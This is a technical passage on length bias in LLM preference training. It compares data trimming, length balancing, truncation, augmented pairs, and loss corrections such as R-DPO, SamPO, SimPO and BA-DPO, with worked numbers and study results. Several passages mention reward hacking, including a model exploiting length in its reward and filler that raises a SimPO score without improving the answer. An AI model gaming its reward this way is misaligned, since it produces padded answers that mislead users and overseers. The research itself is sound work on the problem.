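| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

People preferred detailed answers to the reference, and about half of that preference remained when the reference was of similar length. The win rate for the detailed answers in the second row fell from 11.6 points above 50% to 6.0 points above.

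Hu and colleagues compare the last column with the first and conclude that length-controlled win rates are badly misaligned with human preferences. This comparison is unfair because people's votes in the first column include whatever effect length had on them. The second column, which shows people's votes at similar length, is closer to what the regression is meant to estimate. Compared with that column, the differences for GPT-4 shrink from 7 to 24 points down to 2 to 10. The regression did much worse on concise answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, where its estimates were still 18 and 22 points above the second column.

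*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested experts on much longer texts. The researchers varied the instructions they gave Claude Opus 4.6 to produce answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising attorneys compared them. The better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, but the attorneys chose it only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply picking the longer text.

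The researchers then reversed the difference in length. They kept the best answer unchanged and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, with the same quality instructions, until it was longer than the best answer by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the best answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the rewrite had about 2,000. Twelve attorneys returned to judge 300 of these pairs. They chose the best answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

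Yang and colleagues separate the two influences by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the part of the advantage associated with length, and $Q$ is the rest. Solving the equations gives 13.3 points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so attorneys would choose the best answer 57% of the time if lengths were balanced. About a third of the original advantage remains, though the 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 57%. The other two thirds can't all count as bias, because the rewritten answers may contain more useful analysis as well as more words.

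Other attorneys scored the original answers against criteria that legal experts had written for each task, which provides a partial check on the answers' content. The best answers were typically twice as long as the weakest, but when the researchers compared answers of different quality on single criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer more often scored higher. The longer answers therefore covered somewhat more of what the experts had listed, but much of the added text earned no extra points. Some of it may be padding, and some may be analysis or persuasive argument that attorneys value but find hard to put on a list.

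## What does trimming or balancing the data by length achieve?

Developers can try to remove a length gap from the preference data before training. They can automate most of this by counting tokens, but a filter based on length alone will also remove pairs in which the chosen response was longer for a good reason.

People use the word "trimming" for several different operations:

- A fixed limit removes every pair whose length delta exceeds a set number of tokens.
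- A percentile limit removes a set share of the pairs, such as the 10% with the largest deltas.
- Length balancing sorts the pairs into bins by the size of their deltas, then removes pairs until each bin has as many negative deltas as positive ones.
- Truncation keeps every pair but cuts the answers short.
- A trimmed average leaves outliers out of a reported statistic and doesn't touch the data.

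After trimming or balancing the data, a developer can count the lost pairs and measure the remaining length gap between chosen and rejected answers in seconds. To find out how the change affects the trained model's answer lengths and scores, the developer has to train at least two models, one with the change and one without.

### The ten pairs after trimming

The ten made-up pairs from earlier had deltas of −60, −20, −5, 0, 10, 15, 30, 80, 250 and 900 tokens. The table shows what each operation does to them. The last column leaves out ties.

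| Operation | Pairs left | Mean delta, tokens | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 120 | 6 of 9 |
| Remove deltas above 100 tokens | 8 | 6.25 | 4 of 7 |
| Remove the top 10% of deltas | 9 | 33 | 5 of 8 |
| Keep the central 80% of deltas | 8 | 45 | 5 of 7 |
| Balance in bins of 10 tokens | 5 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Cut every answer to half its length | 10 | 60 | 6 of 9 |
| Leave the two extremes out of the average | 10 | 45 reported, 120 in the data | 6 of 9 |

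The 100-token limit removes only two pairs, but they are such large outliers that the mean delta falls by 95%. The longer answer is still chosen in 57% of the untied pairs, down from 67%.

The effect of the remaining tilt toward longer chosen answers depends on what the model learns from. In Moya and colleagues' analysis of DPO, the first training step changes the weight on length in proportion to the mean delta, so the limit would remove nearly all of that change. A model that learns only from which answer is longer would lose much less of its signal. Liu and colleagues argue that DPO is most sensitive to pairs with large length differences, which is a reason to trim those pairs first, although their derivation overstates the effect.

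A limit can apply to the delta itself or to its absolute size. The choice makes no difference here, because no delta is below −100. If the dataset had an eleventh pair with a delta of −400, a limit on positive deltas alone would keep it, and the mean would fall to −39 tokens, so the filter would have created a gap in the other direction.

Keeping the central 80% removes one pair from each end, however lopsided the distribution is. In the example, one of the removed pairs favoured the shorter answer, so the longer answer's share of wins rises to 71%.

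*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) filters pairs by log-probability margin rather than length. The margin is the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and the dataset of 5,733 self-generated pairs keeps only those in the central 95%. If the margin is summed over tokens, as the formula implies, pairs with a large length difference will usually have extreme margins, so the filter will also remove much of the length tail. But the reported averages, perplexities of 1.76 and 1.79 and a margin of 0.017, fit a margin measured per token, in which case the filter has little to do with length.

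Balancing removes the tilt completely in the example but costs half the pairs. For a large dataset, there is a simple lower bound on the loss. If the longer answer wins a share $a$ of the untied pairs, balancing removes at least

$$|2a - 1|$$

of them. By the audits described earlier, that is 11% of WebGPT, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD. For Curci and colleagues' pairs from two Gemma models, where the longer answer was chosen 87% of the time, it is about 74%. The loss is greater if some bins favour the longer answer and others favour the shorter one. Developers who generate their own pairs can avoid this cost by penalising length when they pick the two answers, as Chen and colleagues did.

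Discarding pairs can make the trained model perform worse. *LIONs* (2024) compares several ways of selecting preference data, including selection by response length, and training on a dataset ten times larger beat all of them. Only one method, based on the judge's scores, was competitive with random sampling on both benchmarks. In experiments for *Olmo 3*, however, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not levelled off. A developer with more pairs than the training run can use may lose little by discarding some.

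### The length filter in Olmo 3

In 2025, the Olmo 3 developers built preference data for the version of the model that answers without writing out its reasoning. In the chat and multi-turn subsets, they limited the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens. They didn't apply this limit to the other subsets because they had found that longer answers helped on reasoning tasks.

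The filter therefore covered only part of the dataset. Of about 260,000 prompts, 10,000 are multi-turn conversations and 30,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If WildChat makes up most of the chat subset, the filter applied to roughly 15% of the final data. It probably removed a large share of the pairs it applied to, since a fifth of the unfiltered length differences exceeded 500 tokens.

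The developers chose the 100-token limit by experiment. They built datasets with several limits, trained models on each with various learning rates and dataset sizes, and kept the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) for each limit. They then chose among these checkpoints by comparing performance with answer length and by "vibe tests", in which team members tried the models and judged the answers informally. A different model or set of prompts could need a different limit.

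*Olmo 3* reports that after DPO, answers became substantially shorter and scores fell on benchmarks that reward long answers, particularly AIME and MATH. The developers almost always preferred the model with shorter answers in informal tests, and they accepted the lower scores for the sake of usability.

Mathematics scores dropped even though the filter didn't apply to the mathematics subset. The model seems to have learned to give shorter answers from the conversations and carried this over to mathematics problems. Some of the multi-turn conversations may also have contained mathematics, since the developers made them by extending prompts from the Tülu 3 data.

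The developers then started reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints. The one without length control had the best average score, and the length-controlled one scored slightly lower but did better in the informal tests. They report that length control led to the better model after reinforcement learning, even though it had lowered scores after DPO. The run from the length-controlled checkpoint also improved more steadily on most benchmarks. The other run showed earlier signs of instability or decline.

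The developers offer a conjecture to explain the 7-billion-parameter model's result. Reinforcement learning capped each answer at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can do more within that cap. For example, cutting the tokens used on a hard problem from 6,000 to 4,000 doubles the number left for checking the work, from 2,000 to 4,000.

They also found that benchmark scores barely changed between caps of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens for both model sizes, which fits this explanation poorly. If lack of room had held the wordier model back, doubling the cap should have helped it. But they may have compared the caps only on runs from concise checkpoints, which needed the extra room less.

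The developers varied the learning rate and dataset size along with the limit, so the two starting checkpoints may have differed in those too. The comparison between them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. A cleaner test would change only the filter and repeat both stages several times.

A length filter can also conflict with another of their findings, that DPO works best when the chosen response is much better than the rejected one. Their steps to increase this contrast, such as always using the worst answer as the rejected response, tend to widen the length gap too, so a strict limit on length differences may remove some of the pairs with the clearest difference in quality.

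### Balancing the data for a reward model

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested balancing with bins of 10 tokens on the three datasets they had audited. They also tested two other changes to the data.

Random pairing adds new pairs to the dataset. In each one, a prompt's own rejected response is labelled as preferred over a chosen response to a different prompt. The reward model should learn that even a poor answer to the question is better than a good answer to some other question.

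Singhal and colleagues note that random pairing doesn't target length, but it does reduce the length gap. In an added pair, the preferred response comes from the rejected ones and the dispreferred response from the chosen ones, so the average delta is the original one with its sign reversed. They added 25% more pairs this way. If the original mean delta is $\mu$, the new mean is

$$\frac{\mu - 0.25\mu}{1.25} = 0.6\mu$$

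In the ten-pair dataset, that would reduce the mean from 120 tokens to 72. The effect on training may be smaller, since an off-topic answer is easy to recognise and the reward model soon has little left to learn from these pairs.

They also applied a confidence filter to test whether easy pairs were dominating the training. They trained a new reward model on only the pairs that an earlier reward model had ranked with low confidence, about half of the total.

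The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, with the correlation between reward and length in brackets.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| With random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |

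On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for longer answers but left the reward model barely better than guessing. Some of the lost accuracy was unavoidable because the test labels also favour longer answers, so length helps predict them. With the conversion from correlations to probabilities used earlier, the length preference alone would match about 53% of the WebGPT labels at a correlation of 0.72 and just under 50% at −0.13. By this rough estimate, losing the length preference explains three or four of the nine points of lost accuracy. The rest suggests that the balanced model also learned less about other qualities, perhaps because it had fewer training pairs.

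On Stack, balancing the data by length lowered the reward model's accuracy by about eight points, but the model was still right 62% of the time, and its rewards had almost no correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues take this as evidence that a reward model can learn features unrelated to length.

The RLCD result is harder to explain because accuracy fell by seven points and the correlation hardly changed. RLCD's helpful answers probably contain more detail than its deliberately unhelpful ones. Balancing the token counts doesn't stop a reward model from learning to reward detail, and among newly written answers the more detailed ones will usually be longer. The remaining correlation could reflect a preference for detail. Singhal and colleagues suspect instead that reward models rely on easy features such as length even when the data are balanced.

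Random pairing was the only change that lowered the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. The confidence filter lowered accuracy on all three datasets and left most of the correlation on WebGPT and RLCD.

### What balanced reward models teach a policy

Singhal and colleagues then used the new reward models in PPO. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens. The percentages are win rates against standard PPO, judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

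| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| PPO, balanced data | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| PPO, random pairing | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| PPO, low-confidence pairs | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The answers were 42% shorter than with standard PPO, and shorter than before any PPO, but they won 57% of comparisons. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain this win rate. The 256-token cap might explain part of it, because standard PPO pushed most answers to the cap and probably left many unfinished. But answers from random pairing were also at the cap and won just as often, so a gain of this size doesn't require fewer unfinished answers.

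On RLCD, balancing made answers slightly shorter and less successful. Random pairing reduced the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43 but made answers longer than standard PPO did, so a weaker correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

Singhal and colleagues give no PPO result for the balanced WebGPT data, but Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) do in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They applied the same balancing procedure to WebGPT, starting from Vicuna 7B, and measured the reward models' errors separately for pairs where the longer answer was chosen and pairs where the shorter one was.

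| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, longer answer chosen | Errors, shorter answer chosen | Average answer after PPO, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 125 |

Bu and colleagues argue that some questions call for long answers and others for short ones, and that balancing harms the first kind. They give a request for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old as an example of a prompt that deserves a longer answer. They call pairs "length-sensitive" if the chosen response is longer and "length-neutral" if it is shorter. Because errors on length-sensitive pairs rise after balancing, they conclude that balancing overcorrects.

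The argument about prompts is plausible, but these error rates can't establish it, because the pairs are grouped by which answer won, not by what the prompt asked for. A pair in which an annotator chose a padded answer by mistake counts as length-sensitive. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* divides its test pairs the same way and notes that a length-biased reward model gets high accuracy on pairs with longer chosen responses just by exploiting length. Removing the bias has to increase errors in that group, whether or not the prompts needed long answers.

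If the two groups count equally, accuracy is 58.2% for the original reward model and 59.2% for the balanced one. The balanced model did worse overall because pairs with longer chosen responses are more common in WebGPT. This suggests that it lost little besides the length clue, a smaller loss than Singhal and colleagues found on the same dataset.

The answers written after PPO are better evidence of overcorrection. Answers averaged 198 tokens before PPO, 261 after PPO with the original reward model, and 125 after PPO with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the balanced model's answers in 25% of comparisons and the original's in 45%, and called the rest ties. The balanced model lost by a wider margin on length-sensitive prompts (20% wins, 56% losses) than on length-neutral ones (30% wins, 34% losses).

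Answers were 37% shorter after PPO than before, even though the correlation was only −0.11. The KL penalty was weak ($\beta = 0.007$), so a small preference could have a large effect. Under the earlier bell-curve formula, if answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a reward loss of 0.02 per 100 extra tokens would be enough to produce a drop of this size.

The loss of accuracy from balancing also varied between test sets. When Bu and colleagues tested the WebGPT reward models on part of the HH data, balancing cut the correlation with length from 0.66 to 0.32, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. On Stack, accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

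### Cutting the answers short

Truncation keeps every pair but discards text. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every pair to between a quarter and a half of their tokens, to see whether the difference between a chosen and a rejected response already shows in the opening. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

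| Training data | Full answers | 50% kept | 40% kept | 33% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Preference | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Discarding half of every answer hardly changed the overall scores of three of the reward models and improved the fourth's, but some scores in individual categories changed a lot. Cutting the answers in Skywork-Preference by half lowered accuracy on chat from 81% to 73% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 78%.

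DPO gave similar results. Qi and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Skywork-Preference. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.5% to 24.9% after training on full answers and to 25.2% after training on half of each answer. Training on a quarter of each answer brought no improvement, with a win rate of 21.1%.

These results are weaker evidence about length bias than they might seem. If both responses keep the same share of their tokens, the length difference shrinks in proportion, but the longer response is still longer. A reward model can therefore still learn to rely on length from truncated pairs. The results are consistent with the opening of an answer revealing its quality, but also with the reward model still using length.

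A cap at a fixed number of tokens would reduce the gap more, because it shortens only the longest answers. Either kind of cut also affects what the model learns about stopping, because a shortened answer usually breaks off mid-thought. If the training program then adds an end-of-answer token, DPO may teach the model to stop there. If it doesn't, the pairs no longer teach the model directly where an answer should end.

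Qi and colleagues present truncation as a partial remedy for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, because they think it removes noise from the data. But they warn that a model trained this way may improve on benchmarks while moving further from what people value, because training aligns only the first part of its answers. For example, a medical answer with a good opening and a dangerous last paragraph would seem acceptable in a truncated dataset because the last paragraph would be missing.

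### Adding pairs

Two methods from 2026 add pairs designed to separate length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o mini to edit existing answers. Some edits change the length but keep the meaning, for example by inserting or deleting filler. Others keep the length but change the content, for example by removing a detail or replacing a fact.

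After discarding the pairs with the most extreme differences in length, they began with 50,000 in which the chosen response was clearly longer. A small reward model ranked the two answers in each pair before and after edits that changed only length. They classed a pair as length-biased if the ranking flipped in more than half of these comparisons, and 47% of pairs met that threshold.

When the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, the researchers shorten A to the length of B without changing its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, they add a training pair with B as chosen and the shortened A as rejected. They also add pairs that compare an original answer with a version of the same length but worse content. This produced 412,286 training pairs.

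The new label is the weak point because it depends on a 3-billion-parameter reward model and on an edit that is supposed to preserve meaning. If the shortened version of A has lost a useful detail, B may win for a good reason, but the new pair then teaches that A's content was worse all along. A separate classifier checks whether each edit preserved the meaning, but it could miss small omissions.

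Kim and colleagues tested the reward models on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using only pairs in which the preferred answer was much shorter. Accuracy rose from 25% to 49% when they retrained an existing reward model on the new pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the retrained model no longer favoured long answers but did no better than chance at picking the preferred one. On the original RewardBench, its average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also close to guessing.

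The policies trained with these reward models did better than those accuracies would suggest. All of them had 3 billion parameters, and the win rates are against Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| PPO, original reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| PPO, ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
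| PPO, retrained reward model | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The retrained reward model cut answer length by 45% and raised both win rates. Brevity alone can't explain the higher win rates, because the policy trained with ODIN gave answers about as short and won far less often. Perhaps the added pairs taught the reward model to recognise filler and missing details in this policy's answers, a skill that RewardBench may barely test. The experiment is worth repeating with a reward model that starts well above chance.

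In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues observe that fine-tuned models often fail to follow explicit instructions about length. They train on an augmented dataset so that the reward model can distinguish content preferences from length requirements. They apply this method to reward models and a version of DPO, and report less length bias and better adherence to length instructions across several models and datasets.

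An explicit length instruction states how long the user wants the answer to be, which an ordinary preference label does not. If a user asks for fewer than 50 words, a 200-word answer fails the request, and nobody has to guess whether an annotator liked the extra text. Most prompts contain no such instruction, so the reward model still has to infer from the question how much detail the user wants.

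## Can the loss or the reward be corrected for length instead?

Trimming and balancing change which pairs a model learns from. A developer can also keep every pair and change the formula that turns pairs into training updates. Some corrections subtract an assumed preference for length from the labels, and others change how DPO counts tokens.

As before, $u$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-u)$.

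### Subtracting a preference for length

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed R-DPO, a length-regularised version of DPO. They subtract a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat DPO's derivation. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \alpha\Delta\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the length delta. A plus sign may look wrong for a penalty. The term $\alpha\Delta$ is the part of the label that the loss attributes to length. If the chosen response is longer, this part already explains some of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair.

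The pair's weight in the gradient changes to $\sigma(-u-\alpha\Delta)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and equal implicit rewards, the weights are:

| Length delta, tokens | Weight in DPO | Weight in R-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −100 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +100 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| +500 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

R-DPO works a little like gradual tail trimming, since a pair whose chosen response is 500 tokens longer than the rejected one has almost no influence at first. But it also nearly doubles the weight of a pair whose chosen response is 500 tokens shorter.

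The result depends on $\alpha$. If the labels follow a reward of $q + b|y|$, as in the earlier calculations, the best policy under R-DPO is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{(b-\alpha)|y|/\beta}$$

The preference for length disappears only if $\alpha = b$. Suppose $b = 0.004$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, and one of two equally good answers is 100 tokens longer. Training then multiplies the odds of writing the longer answer rather than the shorter one by 0.37, so setting $\alpha$ just 0.001 too high is enough to turn a preference for long answers into one for short answers. The developer also has to decide how much of $b$ is bias.

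In their own experiments, Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005 and 0.01 for HH, and to between 0.05 and 0.5 for Reddit TL;DR, whose summaries are much shorter. The regularised models' answers were only slightly longer than the supervised model's, and their lengths were no longer rare in the data. Win rates rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

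A developer could also limit length by raising $\beta$, which holds the policy closer to the reference model. Some of the R-DPO models trained with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of an ordinary DPO model with $\beta = 0.5$, but had higher win rates, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR, with GPT-4 as judge. They had also moved further from the reference model. A large $\beta$ apparently stopped the policy from learning other things that the judge valued, while R-DPO mainly limited length.

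The HH result doesn't fit the rough earlier estimate that the labels favoured length by about 0.0006 per token. If that estimate were right, the optimal policy at $\alpha = 0.01$ would give much shorter answers than the supervised model, but the trained model's answers were slightly longer. Training probably stopped well short of the optimum, or the policy generalised from the pairs in a way the formula doesn't describe. Either way, a developer can't calculate the right $\alpha$ from the length gap and has to find it by training models.

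### Changing how DPO counts tokens

Several other methods target DPO's sum over tokens, which gives longer answers more terms. SamPO, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, compares the same number of tokens from each response. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the reference model's. SamPO uses

$$u_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_c} \ell_{c,t} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_r} \ell_{r,t}$$

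where $S_c$ and $S_r$ are random samples of $m$ tokens from the chosen and rejected responses, and $m$ is the length of the shorter response. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, SamPO uses all 200 tokens of the rejected response and a random 200 from the chosen one. If every $\ell_t$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, ordinary DPO gives the chosen response a lead of 0.1, and SamPO gives it none.

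LD-DPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the tokens in order and discounts those of the longer response that lie beyond the end of the shorter one. The longer response's reward is then

$$\beta\left[\sum_{t \le m} \ell_t + \lambda \sum_{t > m} \ell_t\right]$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the excess tokens. In the example with 300 and 200 tokens, $\lambda = 0.5$ halves the lead to 0.05.

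Length-normalised DPO divides each response's sum by its number of tokens:

$$u_{\text{LN}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \sum_{t} \ell_{c,t} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \sum_{t} \ell_{r,t}$$

An average is hundreds of times smaller than a sum over hundreds of tokens, so a developer has to use a larger $\beta$ or scale the result back up. Lu and colleagues multiplied the average by the mean length of the two responses. They preferred SamPO because averaging smooths out differences between tokens. But averaged over many random samples, SamPO's sum for a response equals the response's average $\ell_t$ times the length of the shorter response, so the methods differ mainly in scale and sampling noise.

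SimPO, also from 2024, averages over tokens and drops the reference model:

$$u_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should lead the rejected one. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but it also removes DPO's explicit tie to the model that training started from.

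In the original tests, Lu and colleagues reported that SamPO improved on DPO by 5% to 12% with less verbosity, and LD-DPO produced shorter answers than DPO. But equalizing token counts doesn't remove a preference for longer answers from the labels.

A policy that ends its answer with the same probability $h$ at every step shows why. If $s$ is the log-odds of stopping, the log-probability of writing exactly $n$ tokens changes with $s$ at a rate of

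$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log P(|y| = n) = 1 - nh$$

Raising $s$ increases the probability of answers shorter than the average length, $1/h$, and decreases the probability of longer ones. The table compares how the first training step would change $s$, leaving out the factors that every pair shares. The last column assumes a chosen response of 300 tokens, a rejected one of 200 and $h = 0.005$.

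| Loss | Push on the log-odds of stopping | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-h\Delta$ | −0.50 |
| SamPO, averaged over samples | $-\Delta / \max(\lvert y_c\rvert, \lvert y_r\rvert)$ | −0.33 |
| Length-normalised DPO, scaled up | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\,(\lvert y_c\rvert + \lvert y_r\rvert)/(\lvert y_c\rvert\,\lvert y_r\rvert)$ | −0.42 |

All three pushes are negative, so all three losses make the policy less likely to stop. SamPO and length normalisation change the size of the push, but its direction still depends on which response is longer.

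R-DPO can cancel the push toward longer responses across a dataset. In the earlier example, every pair differs by 100 tokens and the longer response wins 60% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.0041$, pairs with a longer chosen response have a weight of 0.4 and the others have a weight of 0.6. The two groups then have equal total weight, because $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 \times 0.6$.

This model leaves out the content of the answers and covers only the first step. Its prediction for LD-DPO is also wrong. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the push in the example would be −0.75, stronger than DPO's, yet Liu and colleagues' answers became shorter. The model is more useful as a warning that equal token counts needn't produce answers of neutral length. Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment is consistent with this, since SamPO cut answers to two words when the chosen responses were shorter.

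### A shortcut through the average

Averaging also creates a new way to raise a score without improving an answer. Suppose each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5, so the average log-probability is −0.69. Adding 50 tokens of predictable filler, each with a probability of 0.9, raises the average to −0.50, so the padded answer scores higher under SimPO. The total log-probability falls from −69 to −75, because each added token lowers it.

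SimPO doesn't necessarily teach a model to pad, because the loss compares fixed responses and the labels determine which score should rise. But if a chosen response ends in predictable filler, its score is already high, so the policy learns less from the pair.

Length-normalised training can also cause models to stop too early. The 2024 paper REFA reports that a model can satisfy a length-normalised loss by cutting low-quality answers short instead of learning what is wrong with their content. Its method therefore regulates the probability of the end-of-answer token directly. As with DPO's longer answers, part of the problem seems to be when the model stops, which correcting the loss for token count affects only indirectly.

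### Estimating the bias during training

R-DPO requires a developer to choose $\alpha$. BA-DPO, which Ferrara and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates the size of the bias while it trains the policy. The developer first declares an attribute, such as being much longer than the other response. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u + \theta\,(\delta_c - \delta_r)\big)$$

where $\delta_c$ is 1 if the chosen response has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_r$ is the same for the rejected response. The new parameter $\theta$ is the annotators' preference for the attribute, in log-odds. If both responses have the attribute or neither does, the term vanishes and the pair works as in DPO.

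Training adjusts $\theta$ and the policy together, starting from $\theta = 0$ and the reference model. If long responses win more often than the loss predicts, the gradient raises $\theta$. As $\theta$ rises, bias accounts for more of those wins in the loss, so training pushes the policy less towards long responses. With $\theta = 0.8$ and equal implicit rewards, a pair has a weight of 0.31 if the chosen response is the long one and 0.69 if the rejected response is.

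The labels fix only the sum of $\theta$ and the policy's own preference, so they can't determine how much of a preference shared by all annotators is bias. In practice, the split depends on how fast $\theta$ and the policy learn relative to each other. Ferrara and colleagues trained the smaller of their two main models with a learning rate of 0.01 for $\theta$ and 0.0000005 for the policy, so $\theta$ takes up most of the preference before the policy can.

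BA-DPO removes less of the bias when the policy's learning rate is higher. In the earlier test with artificial preferences for certain names, it removed 93% and 84% of DPO's shift on the two attributes. With a policy learning rate four times as high, it removed 72% and 55%, even though the estimated $\theta$ was almost the same. A developer who uses BA-DPO no longer has to choose $\alpha$, but the learning rate now affects how much length bias the policy keeps.

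BA-DPO can also learn a separate bias for each annotator. With 227 annotators and no shared parameter, this worked poorly, because each estimate changes only when that annotator's labels come up in training. Learning one shared average plus a small deviation for each person removed more of the bias. The deviations hardly changed the policy, which doesn't take the annotator's identity as input. They could still help a developer find unusual annotators, since the resulting estimates correlated with the true values at 0.95 or above in the test with artificial biases.

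### The comparison on human labels

Ferrara and colleagues compared the methods on MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. After they removed ties, 30,847 judgements from 227 people remained. In 59% of these, one response was long by the earlier threshold of 1.5 times the other's word count, and the long response won 73% of the time.

They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model three times per method, and measured the average length of answers to 300 new prompts. R-DPO used $\alpha = 0.005$. "Pooled" BA-DPO uses one $\theta$ for everybody. The percentages are the share of DPO's increase in length that each method removed.

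| Training | 0.5B, tokens | Increase removed | 8B, tokens | Increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 378 | 0% |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 383 | −7% |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 45% | 344 | 50% |
| BA-DPO, average and deviations | 335 | 51% | 347 | 46% |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | 317 | 89% |

DPO added 68 tokens to the larger model's answers, compared with the 96 reported earlier for the smaller one. R-DPO removed most of the increase, and BA-DPO removed about half. SamPO did not shorten answers, which would be expected if the labels caused most of the growth, because SamPO does not correct the labels' bias toward longer answers.

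Answer length alone doesn't show which method came closest to the right amount of correction, because some of the longer answers may have been better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also tested the policies on held-out labels. They measured how often the implicit reward agreed with the label when one response was much longer, and subtracted the rate of agreement on other pairs. The difference should be positive for a policy that relies on length, because it should predict labels better when lengths differ greatly.

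| Training | Gap, 0.5B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, average and deviations | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO | −0.040 | −0.038 |

R-DPO's gap is negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as an inverted bias, toward shorter responses. In an earlier set of runs with the 0.5B model, R-DPO matched 46.9% of labels when lengths differed and 51.7% otherwise, compared with 64.0% and 52.1% for DPO and 52.6% and 51.6% for pooled BA-DPO.

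Since the long response wins 73% of the time, a policy that prefers it in a share $q$ of pairs, without regard to which response is better, has an accuracy of

$$0.73\,q + 0.27\,(1-q)$$

By this estimate, the DPO model preferred the long response in about 80% of pairs, pooled BA-DPO in 56% and R-DPO in 43%. R-DPO therefore overcorrected, favoring short responses about as much as BA-DPO still favored long ones, but far less than DPO favored long ones.

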